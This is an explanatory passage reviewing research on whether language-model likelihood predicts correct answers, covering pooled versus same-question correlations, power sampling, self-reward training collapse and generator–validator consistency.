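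According to *Innovation* (2026), which builds on the earlier framework, a fact in this mathematics is any statement that the source documents could contain, so a "valid" statement doesn't have to be true. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks. Real training text also contains falsehoods, and a popular misconception could easily score above the threshold.

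The theorem also limits how often likelihood can be wrong as a judge, but only across a set of easy test cases. If a model makes errors on 10% of birthdays and δ is 0.02, the judge can be wrong about at most 6% of these cases. They are easy because the valid responses appear as often as they do in the training text, so common answers dominate, and the invalid ones are chosen at random rather than for their plausibility. Kalai and colleagues' analysis of unlearnable facts also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way. A correct answer in an unusual wording would fall below the threshold but hardly affect the judge's error rate, because such answers seldom appear in the test. A judge with a low overall error rate can therefore still reject the long sentence about Canberra.

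## Whether likelier responses are more often correct

A likelihood score can be useful without being a calibrated probability, as long as likelier responses are right more often than less likely ones. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) found that this tends to hold when comparing answers to different questions, but usually not when comparing answers to the same question.

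### Four comparisons

Zenn and Geiping used 14 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. Half were base models and half were post-trained. They took up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition math), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (only the abstract algebra, anatomy and astronomy subjects), MedQA (medical exams), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (instruction following that a program can check). They capped responses at 3,072 tokens.

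The models wrote their responses using eight decoding methods, which are procedures for choosing tokens. Four adjust the probabilities one token at a time, either by lowering the temperature or by excluding unlikely tokens. The other four aim for responses that are likely as a whole: beam search, best-of-N (which draws N responses and keeps the most likely one) and two approximations of the power distribution.

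| Comparison | What stays fixed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | model, benchmark, method and setting | whether the questions with likelier responses are the ones the model gets right |
| Within a prompt | all of these and the prompt | whether the likelier of two answers to one question is right |
| Within a method | model, benchmark and method | whether settings that give likelier responses raise accuracy |
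| Across methods | model and benchmark | whether methods that give likelier responses are more accurate |

### Different questions

Within a dataset, the correlation between log-probability and correctness was mostly positive. It was strongest on MATH500, for both base and post-trained models. On IFEval it was negative for base models, often strongly, and slightly positive for post-trained models. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models were trained on little instruction-following data, or that they do not reliably distinguish likely text that obeys a formatting instruction from likely text that ignores it. The decoding method made little difference, except for beam search, which in their software divides the score by length.

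The reported correlations look stronger than they would for individual responses. Zenn and Geiping sorted responses by log-probability into ten equal groups and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 60% in the least likely group to 70% in the most likely. The correlation is then 1 between groups but below 0.1 between individual responses. A rank correlation on individual responses gave the same pattern across models and benchmarks, with less extreme values.

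Using the mean log-probability instead of the total also left the rank correlations nearly unchanged. Since the two scores tend to have opposite length biases, length is unlikely to explain the whole result. But it is still a strong competing explanation on math. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same 500 math problems and found that response length alone had an AUROC of 84% to 93%.

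The within-dataset correlation was higher where the model was more accurate. Across all combinations of model, method and benchmark, it correlated with accuracy at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. These combinations cluster by benchmark, though, so the trend depends largely on differences among six benchmarks.

On multiple-choice tests, part of this trend is arithmetic. Some right answers there are lucky guesses, and no score computed from the model's output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi works out the limit this places on AUROC. Suppose a model has accuracy a on questions where guessing succeeds at rate c, and it either knows an answer or guesses at random. It then knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

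K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a.

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of four-option GPQA questions correctly. By this formula, 18% of its answers came from knowledge, more than half of its correct answers were guesses, and no confidence score could have an AUROC above 73.5%.

Real scores can fall well below such a ceiling. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested three scores based on the probabilities for the first token of an answer. Their AUROC was between 77% and 89% on MedQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but between 45% and 47% on MedXpertQA, a harder set of medical questions. Five methods of recalibrating the scores barely helped, because their ranking was close to random.

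### Different answers to the same question

To compare responses to the same prompt, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 per prompt at a temperature of 0.25. The correlations between likelihood and correctness were spread symmetrically around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average. The correlations tended to be higher for prompts that the model answered correctly more often, but they varied so much that this trend is of little use for predicting the correlation on any single prompt.

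An average of zero could result from real positive and negative relationships that cancel out. Chance also contributes to the spread, since sets of 32 responses with no underlying relationship would still give rank correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.18. The low temperature may have weakened the correlations by leaving few unlikely responses to compare with the likely ones.

Other studies do find a relationship, but a weak one. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) sampled 30 responses per question from nine instruction-tuned models on four reasoning benchmarks. When they compared a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, the correct one had the higher geometric mean of token probabilities 59.0% of the time.

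Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, made both kinds of comparison with five reasoning models on GPQA and two sets of competition math problems. They did not use sequence likelihood, but one of their four measures is close to the mean log-probability. It averages the log-probability of the top-ranked token at each position, whether or not the model chose that token. Given a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, this measure ranked the correct one higher 52.8% of the time. Given two questions, 65.9% of the time it gave a higher score to the question that the model answered correctly more often. The best measure, based on the gap between the first and twentieth most likely tokens, scored 61.5% and 74.0%, respectively.

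All four measures scored higher between questions than within them, for every model and benchmark. Some of that advantage comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which a within-question comparison can't include. When Zhou and colleagues removed those questions, the best measure's score between questions fell from 74.0% to 66.6%.

### How pooling creates a correlation

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one ten times each, with these results:

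| Question | Log-probability | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −10 | 4 | 1 |
| Easy | −12 | 4 | 1 |
| Hard | −30 | 1 | 4 |
| Hard | −32 | 1 | 4 |

On the easy question, 80% of responses are correct at either log-probability, compared with 20% on the hard question. Within each question, the correlation is therefore zero and the AUROC is 50%. But pooling all 20 responses gives a correlation of 0.60 and an AUROC of 80%, because most correct responses belong to the question with the higher log-probabilities.

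*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula:

AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both responses answer the same question. The example has 100 such pairs, of which 32 come from the same question. Log-probability ranks half of those correctly, along with 64 of the other 68, which makes 80 in all.

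Benchmarks have many more than two questions, so λ is usually tiny. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, 99.05% of correct–incorrect pairs came from different questions. Their best measure had a pooled AUROC of 79.9%, but it ranked only 58.3% of same-question pairs correctly. When a study collects one response per question, as is common, λ is zero, and differences in difficulty between questions could produce any AUROC it reports.

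So a high likelihood can indicate that a question is easy for the model without indicating which of its answers is best. A single high score could reflect an easy question or a better answer, and only repeated answers to the same question can distinguish the two.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the first 1,000 tokens of a response were about as useful as the whole response for ranking questions by difficulty, but the start of a response was nearly useless for predicting whether that response would be correct. Evidence about correctness was stronger near the end. Scoring only the tokens of the final answer raised the same-question figure to 63.3% on average.

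### Using likelihood to choose

Developers can try to make a model more accurate by generating text in ways that produce likelier responses. Zenn and Geiping found that they could almost always make a method's responses likelier by changing its settings, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Even when they chose each method's best setting after seeing the results, no method reliably beat ordinary low-temperature sampling across benchmarks, and methods that produced likelier responses were not consistently more accurate. Beam search looked better or worse depending on whether they measured likelihood by the total or the mean, but neither was consistently related to accuracy.

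Likelihood is also used to weight votes. With self-consistency, a program samples several responses to a question and returns the most common final answer. A weighted version counts likelier responses more heavily. In tests of Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, Zenn and Geiping found that weighting by probability often did worse than a plain majority vote. They attribute this to the lack of correlation between likelihood and correctness among responses to the same prompt.

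Weighting votes by total probability gives a response about 22,000 times the weight of another whose log-probability is 10 nats lower. Long responses can easily differ by that much, so a single response may determine the result.

Taubenfeld and colleagues got better results with milder weights. They weighted each response in proportion to exp(c/T), where c is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A large T makes the weights nearly equal, so the method approaches majority voting, while a small T favors the response with the highest c. They tuned T on a tenth of the questions. Accuracy rose by 1.1% relative to majority voting with five responses per question, and by 0.8% with ten.

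They also tried weighting each response by the model's own judgment of it. After each response, they asked the model to rate it 1 if correct and 0 if not, and used the probability of "1" as the weight. This score, which is close to endorsement as defined here, improved accuracy by 1.6% and 1.1%. It also ranked the correct response higher in 62.3% of same-question pairs, compared with 59.0% for the likelihood score. The gap is small, and a model may judge a response it has just written differently from one that someone else supplies.

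Althoubi found no reliable gain from weighting. None of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark beat majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes did equally well in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest. Althoubi could have missed gains as small as those Taubenfeld and colleagues found, because Althoubi's benchmarks had only 83 to 500 questions each, while theirs had 1,320 to 5,761. But the average improvement on Althoubi's largest benchmark was 0.15 percentage points, so the benefit is at best small.

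### Likelihood against other confidence scores

Most benchmark studies of confidence pool answers to different questions, and sequence likelihood often does well in them. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compares the total log-probability of an answer from Llama 3.2 3B, a small instruction-tuned model, with the confidence from 0 to 100 that the model stated when asked. The last column shows a combined score that also uses agreement in meaning among ten further responses.

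| Benchmark | Likelihood AUROC | Stated confidence AUROC | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 67.3% | 64.6% | 68.7% |
| SQuAD (answers found in a passage) | 83.6% | 57.3% | 84.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 84.1% | 70.0% | 84.1% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 83.8% | 54.8% | 78.6% |

Stated confidence did badly partly because it hardly varied. On GSM8K, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, but it answered only 65% of the questions correctly. Asking the model five times and counting agreement among its answers raised the AUROC to as much as 77.5%, still below the figure for likelihood. However, the methods were not scored on exactly the same answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 50% in the runs that asked for a confidence rating and 61% in the runs that used likelihood.

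Larger models give more useful ratings. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an AUROC of 80.9% for the stated confidence of Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 73.4% for agreement among ten responses. For Qwen3.5 397B, the AUROC was 81.4% for stated confidence and 70.5% for the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. The comparison did not include sequence likelihood, so it doesn't show whether likelihood would still perform better on such models. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review with its own tests, found that no type of score was best at both calibration and ranking on open-ended questions.

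Whether token probability or stated confidence better predicts correctness can also depend on the text that precedes the answer when its probability is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) changed only that text and kept the answers, stated confidence and correctness labels fixed. Across five open models and four question-answering datasets, the change moved the AUROC gap between the two measures by 18.9 percentage points, more than the 14.5-point gap itself. A claim that either measure is better is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

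### Long answers and reasoning models

A single score is less useful for a long response because some parts can be right while others are wrong. According to *IUQ* (2026), scores based on token probabilities become less effective as responses grow longer. *IUQ* instead asks the model short questions about each claim in the response and scores those answers.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) gave more than 50 models tasks with long outputs that a program can check piece by piece, such as multiplying matrices. They scored each piece separately. Scores based on token probabilities did better than stated confidence, and of these scores, the summed log-probability was best at ranking correct pieces above incorrect ones. Each sum covers a single number or line, so it avoids much of the length problem that affects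 sums over a whole response.

Even so, the scores often didn't show which parts of a response were wrong. When Amit and colleagues compared the smallest pieces of the same output, such as the entries of one matrix, many models had an AUROC between 45% and 70%. The scores did better on whole lines compared across outputs, where differences in difficulty can again help.

Amit and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same design and size, and instruction-tuned models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Reasoning greatly increased the share of correct pieces but made likelihood worse at ranking them above incorrect ones. AUROC fell by 23.3% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 70% to about 54%. Likelihood therefore doesn't always become more informative as accuracy rises, despite the trend across benchmarks that Zenn and Geiping found.

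Zenn and Geiping give little evidence on reasoning models. They ran Qwen3 with its thinking mode on but kept the 3,072-token limit. The models often reached the limit before answering, and accuracy fell on three of the six benchmarks. For these runs, they reported accuracy and length but not the correlation between likelihood and correctness.

Althoubi also used Qwen3's thinking mode, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six confidence signals. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the log-probability of the final answer had a weight of +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with it on. The model's parameters were the same in both modes, so the sign change came from the reasoning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both modes and nearly five times as large with thinking on. Each weight depends on the other five signals, so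 a negative weight doesn't prove that likelier answers were wrong more often overall. Althoubi argues that the probability of the final tokens reflects how firmly the reasoning settled on an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

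## What happens when likelihood is pushed up

The correlations reported so far come from responses that models wrote normally. A harder test is to raise likelihood deliberately, either by selecting likelier responses or by training a model to write them. If likelihood tracked quality, responses should keep improving as their likelihood rises. The experiments in this section mostly measure correctness, and none collects the model's verdict, so they test likelihood as a guide to what is right rather than to what the model endorses.

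### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a way to favor likely responses without always choosing the likeliest one. Their target, the power distribution, raises the probability of each complete response to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π_α(y | x) = π(y | x)^α / Σ π(y′ | x)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′. At α = 4, the usual setting, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the most likely response.

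Lowering the temperature to 0.25 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but one token at a time, ignoring what each token leads to. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that has to work out 2 + 2. The model has a 40% chance of starting with a plan and a 60% chance of starting with a guess. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55% of the time.

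| Response | Original model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, answer 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, answer 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, answer 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, answer 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Total correct | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

At low temperature the model usually guesses, because guessing is the more likely first step. The power distribution compares whole responses, and the most likely one starts with planning. Ji and colleagues show that, to get the power distribution's odds for the first step, each step's low-temperature probability is multiplied by the sum of the α-th powers of the probabilities of its continuations. With α = 4, this sum is 0.95⁴ + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.81 for planning and 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.13 for guessing, so the odds of planning are about six times as high as at low temperature.

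The correction favors openings with predictable continuations, whether or not those continuations are correct. If planning led to the wrong answer, 5, with a probability of 0.95, the power distribution would favor planning just as strongly. Accuracy would then fall from 35% under the original model to 31% under the power distribution.

### When sharpening helps

Researchers call this concentration of probability on likely responses "sharpening". A simple identity gives its effect on any feature f of a response, such as its correctness or its length. As α increases, the average of f changes at a rate equal to its covariance with log-probability:

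d E_α[f] / dα = Cov_α(f, log π),

where both the average and the covariance are taken under the power distribution. To derive this, note that log π_α(y | x) equals α log π(y | x) minus the logarithm of the normalizing sum. The derivative of that second term is the average log-probability. Each response's probability therefore grows at a rate of π_α(y | x) times the amount by which its log-probability exceeds the average. Multiplying by f and summing over all responses gives the covariance.

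Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, apply the identity to correctness. If P is the probability of a correct response at a given α, then

dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones. Sharpening a little more helps when δ is positive and hurts when it is negative. In the 2 + 2 example, δ starts at 0.46 nats, so accuracy initially rises by about 9 percentage points per unit of α.

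The relevant correlation is the within-prompt one, because the comparison is between responses to the same question. *When are likely answers right?* found this correlation to be positive on average only for MATH500. A positive δ can also turn negative as α grows, because δ changes at a rate equal to the variance of log-probability among correct responses minus the variance among incorrect ones. In the limit, accuracy on a question depends only on whether the single most likely response is correct. Accuracy can therefore rise and then fall to zero, or fall and then rise to 100%.

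Xiao and colleagues tried five exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 questions. Accuracy peaked at an exponent of 16 on one question and reached 100% at 2 on another. Choosing the best exponent for each question would have beaten a fixed exponent of 4 by 17 percentage points on average. Some of that gap is due to chance, since they drew only 16 responses per setting and the best of five noisy scores tends to be too high.

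Their own method adjusts α for each question, raising it if more likely responses tend to agree with other responses on the final answer and lowering it if they tend to disagree. It needs to measure agreement because likelihood alone doesn't reveal the sign of δ. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for a fixed exponent. But voting may account for much of the gain, since the method includes a final majority vote, and Ji and colleagues got 78.9% from the same model with ordinary majority voting.

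### The gains from power sampling

Exact sampling from the power distribution is impractical because the normalizing sum covers every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which makes repeated random revisions. The program generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It accepts the new version with a probability that depends on both versions' likelihoods raised to the power α and on how likely the rewriting step is to produce each, and otherwise keeps the old one. After ten attempted revisions, it moves on to the next block. This generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

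The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in math. The last row is for a version trained with rewards for correct answers to math problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

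Power sampling involves no training and uses no information about the right answers, yet it came close to reward training on math and science and did better on code. The responses didn't get shorter, averaging 679 tokens on MATH500 compared with 600 for plain sampling. This is strong evidence that likelihood contains information about correctness that plain sampling doesn't use.

However, low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500. Power sampling's advantage over low temperature was also less consistent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges how helpful the responses are. It scored higher for two of Karan and Du's three models and slightly lower for the third.

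Ji and colleagues developed a faster sampler and also tried it on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had already gone through reward training. The sampler raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 only from 49.2% to 50.2%. Choosing the most likely of 32 responses left accuracy at 49.2%, and sampling at low temperature reduced it to 41.2%. Reward training may already have produced most of the gain that sharpening offers. Karan and Du found that their reward-trained model's responses were concentrated where the base model's length-averaged likelihood was highest.

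### Sampling or searching

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that these samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In Karan and Du's method, the old and new versions of a text often differ by tens of nats in log-likelihood. When they do, the program almost always keeps the likelier version, so it behaves like a search for likely text, and the exact value of α makes little difference.

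Power-SMC, a later method, generates many responses in parallel and periodically replaces those with low weights with copies of those with high weights. Talwar and colleagues started it with 64 partial responses and found that about 8 carried nearly all the weight after 64 tokens. The final responses had only six distinct beginnings among them. On a sample question, the likelihood of the output was nearly the same at α = 1.5, 2 and 4.

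If the samplers work by searching, a simpler search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tested this with best-of-N on low-temperature responses, choosing the response with the highest total or mean log-probability. They also tried a version that pauses every 64 tokens, keeps the 4 most likely of 16 partial responses and copies them. The table gives accuracy for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

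| Method | MATH500, base | GPQA, base | MATH500, instruct | GPQA, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0% | 28.6% | 73.1% | 35.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 31.4% | 75.4% | 35.1% |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6% | 32.2% | 75.9% | 36.5% |
| Best-of-N, mean | 67.2% | 32.2% | 77.0% | 36.5% |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0% | 29.7% | 76.9% | 32.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 31.9% | 76.9% | 35.8% |
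| Training toward the power distribution | collapsed | collapsed | 78.4% | 41.0% |

For the base model on MATH500, choosing by total log-probability was slightly worse than taking one low-temperature response, while choosing by the mean gained 4 points. The mean is the total divided by length, so length bias probably canceled out whatever useful information the total contained. The version with copying also uses totals, but it compares unfinished responses of equal length, which may be why it came close to Power-SMC. The GPQA differences are harder to interpret because that test has only 198 questions, so the score from a single run has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

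Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) provide evidence that the sampler does matter in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title. Their sampler revises a response from points where the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, since these often mark a choice of approach. They compared it with best-of-N, which selected responses by mean log-probability, at roughly the same number of generated tokens. Their sampler scored higher than best-of-N from low-temperature responses in five of six tests and from plain samples in all six, although not all of the differences were statistically significant. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 78.8%, compared with 74.4% and 75.7% for the two versions of best-of-N.

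In the same study, selecting for likelihood sometimes lowered accuracy. With Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500, a single low-temperature response was correct 77.6% of the time, while the response with the highest mean log-probability among several was correct 74.4% of the time. On a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy fell from 6.2% to 3.1%. Selecting by mean log-probability had helped in the tests by Talwar and colleagues, so whether it helps depends on the model and the benchmark.

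### Why exact optimization produces short outputs

A model can also learn to produce the power distribution directly. If the reward for a response is its log-probability under the reference model, the penalized-reward optimum given earlier becomes

π(y | x) × exp(log π(y | x)/β) / Z(x) = π(y | x)^(1 + 1/β) / Z(x).

Tomihari and Sato (2026) point out in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that this is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. For example, β = 1/3 gives α = 4.

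Talwar and colleagues trained models toward this target, raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4. After training, the instruction-tuned Qwen model had the best scores in the table on both benchmarks. But training made the base model collapse to overly short outputs, so they reported no accuracy for it. A third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, scored 43.6% on MATH500 after training, lower than its 46.6% with Power-SMC.

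The collapse follows from the definition of the power distribution. Suppose a model gives an empty response with probability 0.001 and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely solutions, all correct, so it is right 99.9% of the time. At α = 2, the empty response and the solutions combined have about equal weight. At α = 4, the solutions have a combined weight of about 10⁶ × (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸, while the empty response has a weight of (10⁻³)⁴ = 10⁻¹². The power distribution then almost always produces the empty response, for the same reason that exact search in translation did.

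Talwar and colleagues conclude that the samplers avoid this problem because they fail to reach their target. They suggest that instruction tuning protects a model by teaching it how long a response should be.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested the role of length more directly. They trained models to maximize log-probability under the original model, with no penalty for moving away from it, which corresponds to an infinite α. In a second version, they left the end-of-response marker out of the likelihood calculation so that the model could not gain by ending its response early. They compared both versions with training on a reward for correct answers. The table gives MATH500 accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct when training stopped early and when it ran to the end.

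| Reward | Stopped early | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Log-probability, without the end marker | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correct answers | 66.8% | 66.9% |

Length accounts for most of the collapse, since accuracy dropped by 44 points in the first row and by only 3 in the second. But even the version without the end marker got worse with more training and never did as well as rewarding correct answers. So likelihood was an imperfect measure of quality even after the researchers removed the incentive to stop early. With a stronger model on harder competition problems, power sampling and beam search both did worse than plain sampling.

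Milder sharpening can avoid the collapse. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) had a model generate candidate responses, weighted them according to the power distribution of a frozen copy of the model, and trained the model on the weighted responses. The result was equivalent to sharpening with an exponent between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on the training settings. Accuracy improved across several model families. One model had already gone through reward training and did not benefit from a lower temperature, but its accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 4.4 points.

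### More correct responses, worse votes

Sharpening can make each response more likely to be correct and still make a majority vote wrong. Suppose three responses, each with a probability of 0.12, give the correct answer, and one response with a probability of 0.22 gives a wrong answer. The remaining 0.42 is spread evenly over 42 responses with 42 different wrong answers. This is how the probabilities change at α = 2:

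| Answer | Original model | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 36% | 45% |
| Main wrong answer | 22% | 51% |
| All other answers | 42% | 4% |

A single response is now more likely to be correct, because the correct answer has gained probability from the scattered errors. But the main wrong answer has gained more, so a vote among many responses will now usually choose it. The power distribution shifts probability toward individually likely responses, while a vote depends on the combined probability of all the responses that give the same answer.

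Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, looked for this effect in three models on three benchmarks. They drew eight responses per question and compared an equal vote with one that weights each response by its probability to the power α − 1, which imitates sampling from the power distribution. With α = 4, the weighted vote did worse in seven of the nine model-benchmark pairs. In one pair, the average probability of a correct response rose from 43% to 46%, while the correct answer went from leading its strongest rival by 13 points to trailing it by 7.

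The largest drop was for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on competition math, where accuracy fell from 34.1% with an equal vote to 15.7% with the weighted vote. Taking only the first response would have given 21.5%. These weights are the cube of the probability weights discussed earlier, so the most likely response is even more apt to decide the vote alone. The weighted vote did worse than a single response, which suggests that the most likely response was worse than a random pick, possibly because it was often short. Eight responses are also too few to approximate the power distribution closely.

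Yang and colleagues' remedy replaces each response's log-probability with its rank among the eight and caps the advantage of the top-ranked responses. Compared with an equal vote, this improved five of the nine results by up to 1.5 points, and the worst loss was 1 point. So the order of the likelihoods helped somewhat, but using their size did more harm than good.

### Training on the model's own confidence

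The idea that a model could improve by learning from its own likelihoods predates power sampling. As Tomihari and Sato explain, Huang and colleagues formalized it in 2024 by treating log-probability as a "self-reward". They define a model as sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it gives nearly all its probability to the response that was most likely under the original model. This training can help even though it adds no new information about which answers are right. A model may rarely produce its best response even when that response is more likely than any other, and training makes it easier to sample.

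The early results were encouraging. According to Talwar and colleagues, Huang and colleagues got consistently better results by selecting responses by log-probability than by always taking the most probable next token. Zhao and colleagues later trained models with self-certainty, a measure of the model's own confidence, as the only reward. On the kind of problems used in training, these models did as well as models rewarded for correct answers. Tomihari and Sato trained models on responses drawn by a power sampler, and these models could match or exceed the sampler's accuracy with much less computation per response. As the covariance identity implies, the gains depended on how well likelihood matched correctness.

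*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) examines a range of rewards that models compute from their own outputs, and concludes that all of them work by amplifying the model's existing preferences. These rewards brought quick gains where the model's initial confidence matched correctness, but with longer training every method eventually collapsed, whatever the settings. *When are likely answers right?* similarly suggests that a model must be accurate enough before it can improve by learning from its own probabilities.

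*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces one such collapse. The reward treated the most common answer among a model's responses as correct, so it measured agreement rather than the likelihood of a single response. Accuracy rose at first and then dropped rapidly. The majority answers had become less accurate before the drop, and training on them reinforced the errors. When the researchers left out the questions with a wrong majority answer, performance stayed stable. But this filtering requires knowing the right answers, which this kind of training is meant to do without.

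*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why training on more problems can make the collapse worse. It cites tests in which training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently failed with 512 or more. Training favors changes that shift all answers in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number, because they can raise agreement on every problem, while a change that helps with one problem raises agreement only on that one. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem and earns a nearly perfect reward.

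Blocking the shared shift prevented collapse in the paper's experiments, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is compatible with the finding about wrong majority answers. A shift toward one answer would produce wrong majorities on many problems, and further training would then reinforce them.

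## Comparing what a model generates with what it judges correct

Most of the evidence so far compares likelihood with correctness rather than with endorsement. Researchers use the term "generator–validator gap" for a mismatch between the answers a model gives and the answers it accepts when asked to judge them.

### From agreement to correlation

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that, in September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false.

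To measure how often a model's judgments agree with its answers, Li and colleagues had the model answer a question and then asked it whether the answer was correct. If they had only asked for correct answers, a model that approves of everything would score 100%, so they sometimes asked for a wrong answer, which a consistent model should then reject. On other tasks, the model chose between its own answer and an alternative, shown in random order. Guessing gives 50% on both kinds of task.

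Average consistency was 79.1% for GPT-3.5, 75.8% for GPT-4 and 59.9% for the open-weight model Alpaca-30B. It varied widely by task, and GPT-4 scored 95.3% on trivia questions but only 62.0% on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation to reach a new total. Some of these failures may come from the generator, since a model also counts as inconsistent if it accidentally writes a right answer when asked for a wrong one. Training Alpaca on its own consistent examples, without any information about which answers were right, raised its consistency to about 93%.

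A consistency rate covers only answers that the model itself gives, so it reveals nothing about a response that the model would seldom write. To cover such responses, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compared two scores across a whole set of candidate answers. One was the validator log-odds. The other was a generator score based on the first token of the answer:

log [P(first token) / (1 − P(first token))].

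Scoring each answer by the likelihood of its first token alone avoids most of the effect of length. But two answers that begin with the same token get the same score, so this method is best suited to answers of a word or two.

Two examples from the small open-weight model Gemma-2-2B show how the scores can differ. The model preferred "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" had a fairly low generator score as a completion of "A poodle is a kind of", ranking 554th among all the examples in the test. "Fruit" was the most probable completion of "Olives are a kind of", but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

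Only the olive example looks like a contradiction. Most people would say that a poodle is a kind of dog, so "dog" takes probability away from "mammal" even if the model treats both as true.

On this task, which tests category membership, the two scores had a correlation of 0.76 overall, but 0.55 among correct items and 0.45 among incorrect ones. The overall correlation is higher partly because both scores are fairly accurate. Suppose half the items are correct, and each score is on average two standard deviations higher for correct items than for incorrect ones. The overall correlation will then be 0.5 even if the scores are unrelated within each group. The correlations within each group are therefore a better guide to how closely likelihood follows the verdict.

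The correlations were lower on other tasks. For words that might replace another word in a sentence, the correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.33 among good replacements. For trivia answers it was 0.19, and for the last word of a passage it was 0.06. The data for these last two tasks contained only right answers, and the model gave most of them high scores both when generating and when judging, which may have left little variation to correlate.

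The overall correlation also depended on the prompts' wording, ranging from 0.54 to 0.78 when Rodriguez and colleagues reworded both prompts for the category task. Because the items came from many different questions, none of these figures is a within-prompt correlation.

Agreement and correlation can also move in opposite directions. After a version of Li and colleagues' training, Gemma-2-2B accepted its own answers on the word-replacement task 93.4% of the time, up from 41.5%, but the correlation fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.55. This comparison used the simple agreement measure, which a model can raise by approving of everything.

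### What an ideally consistent agent would do

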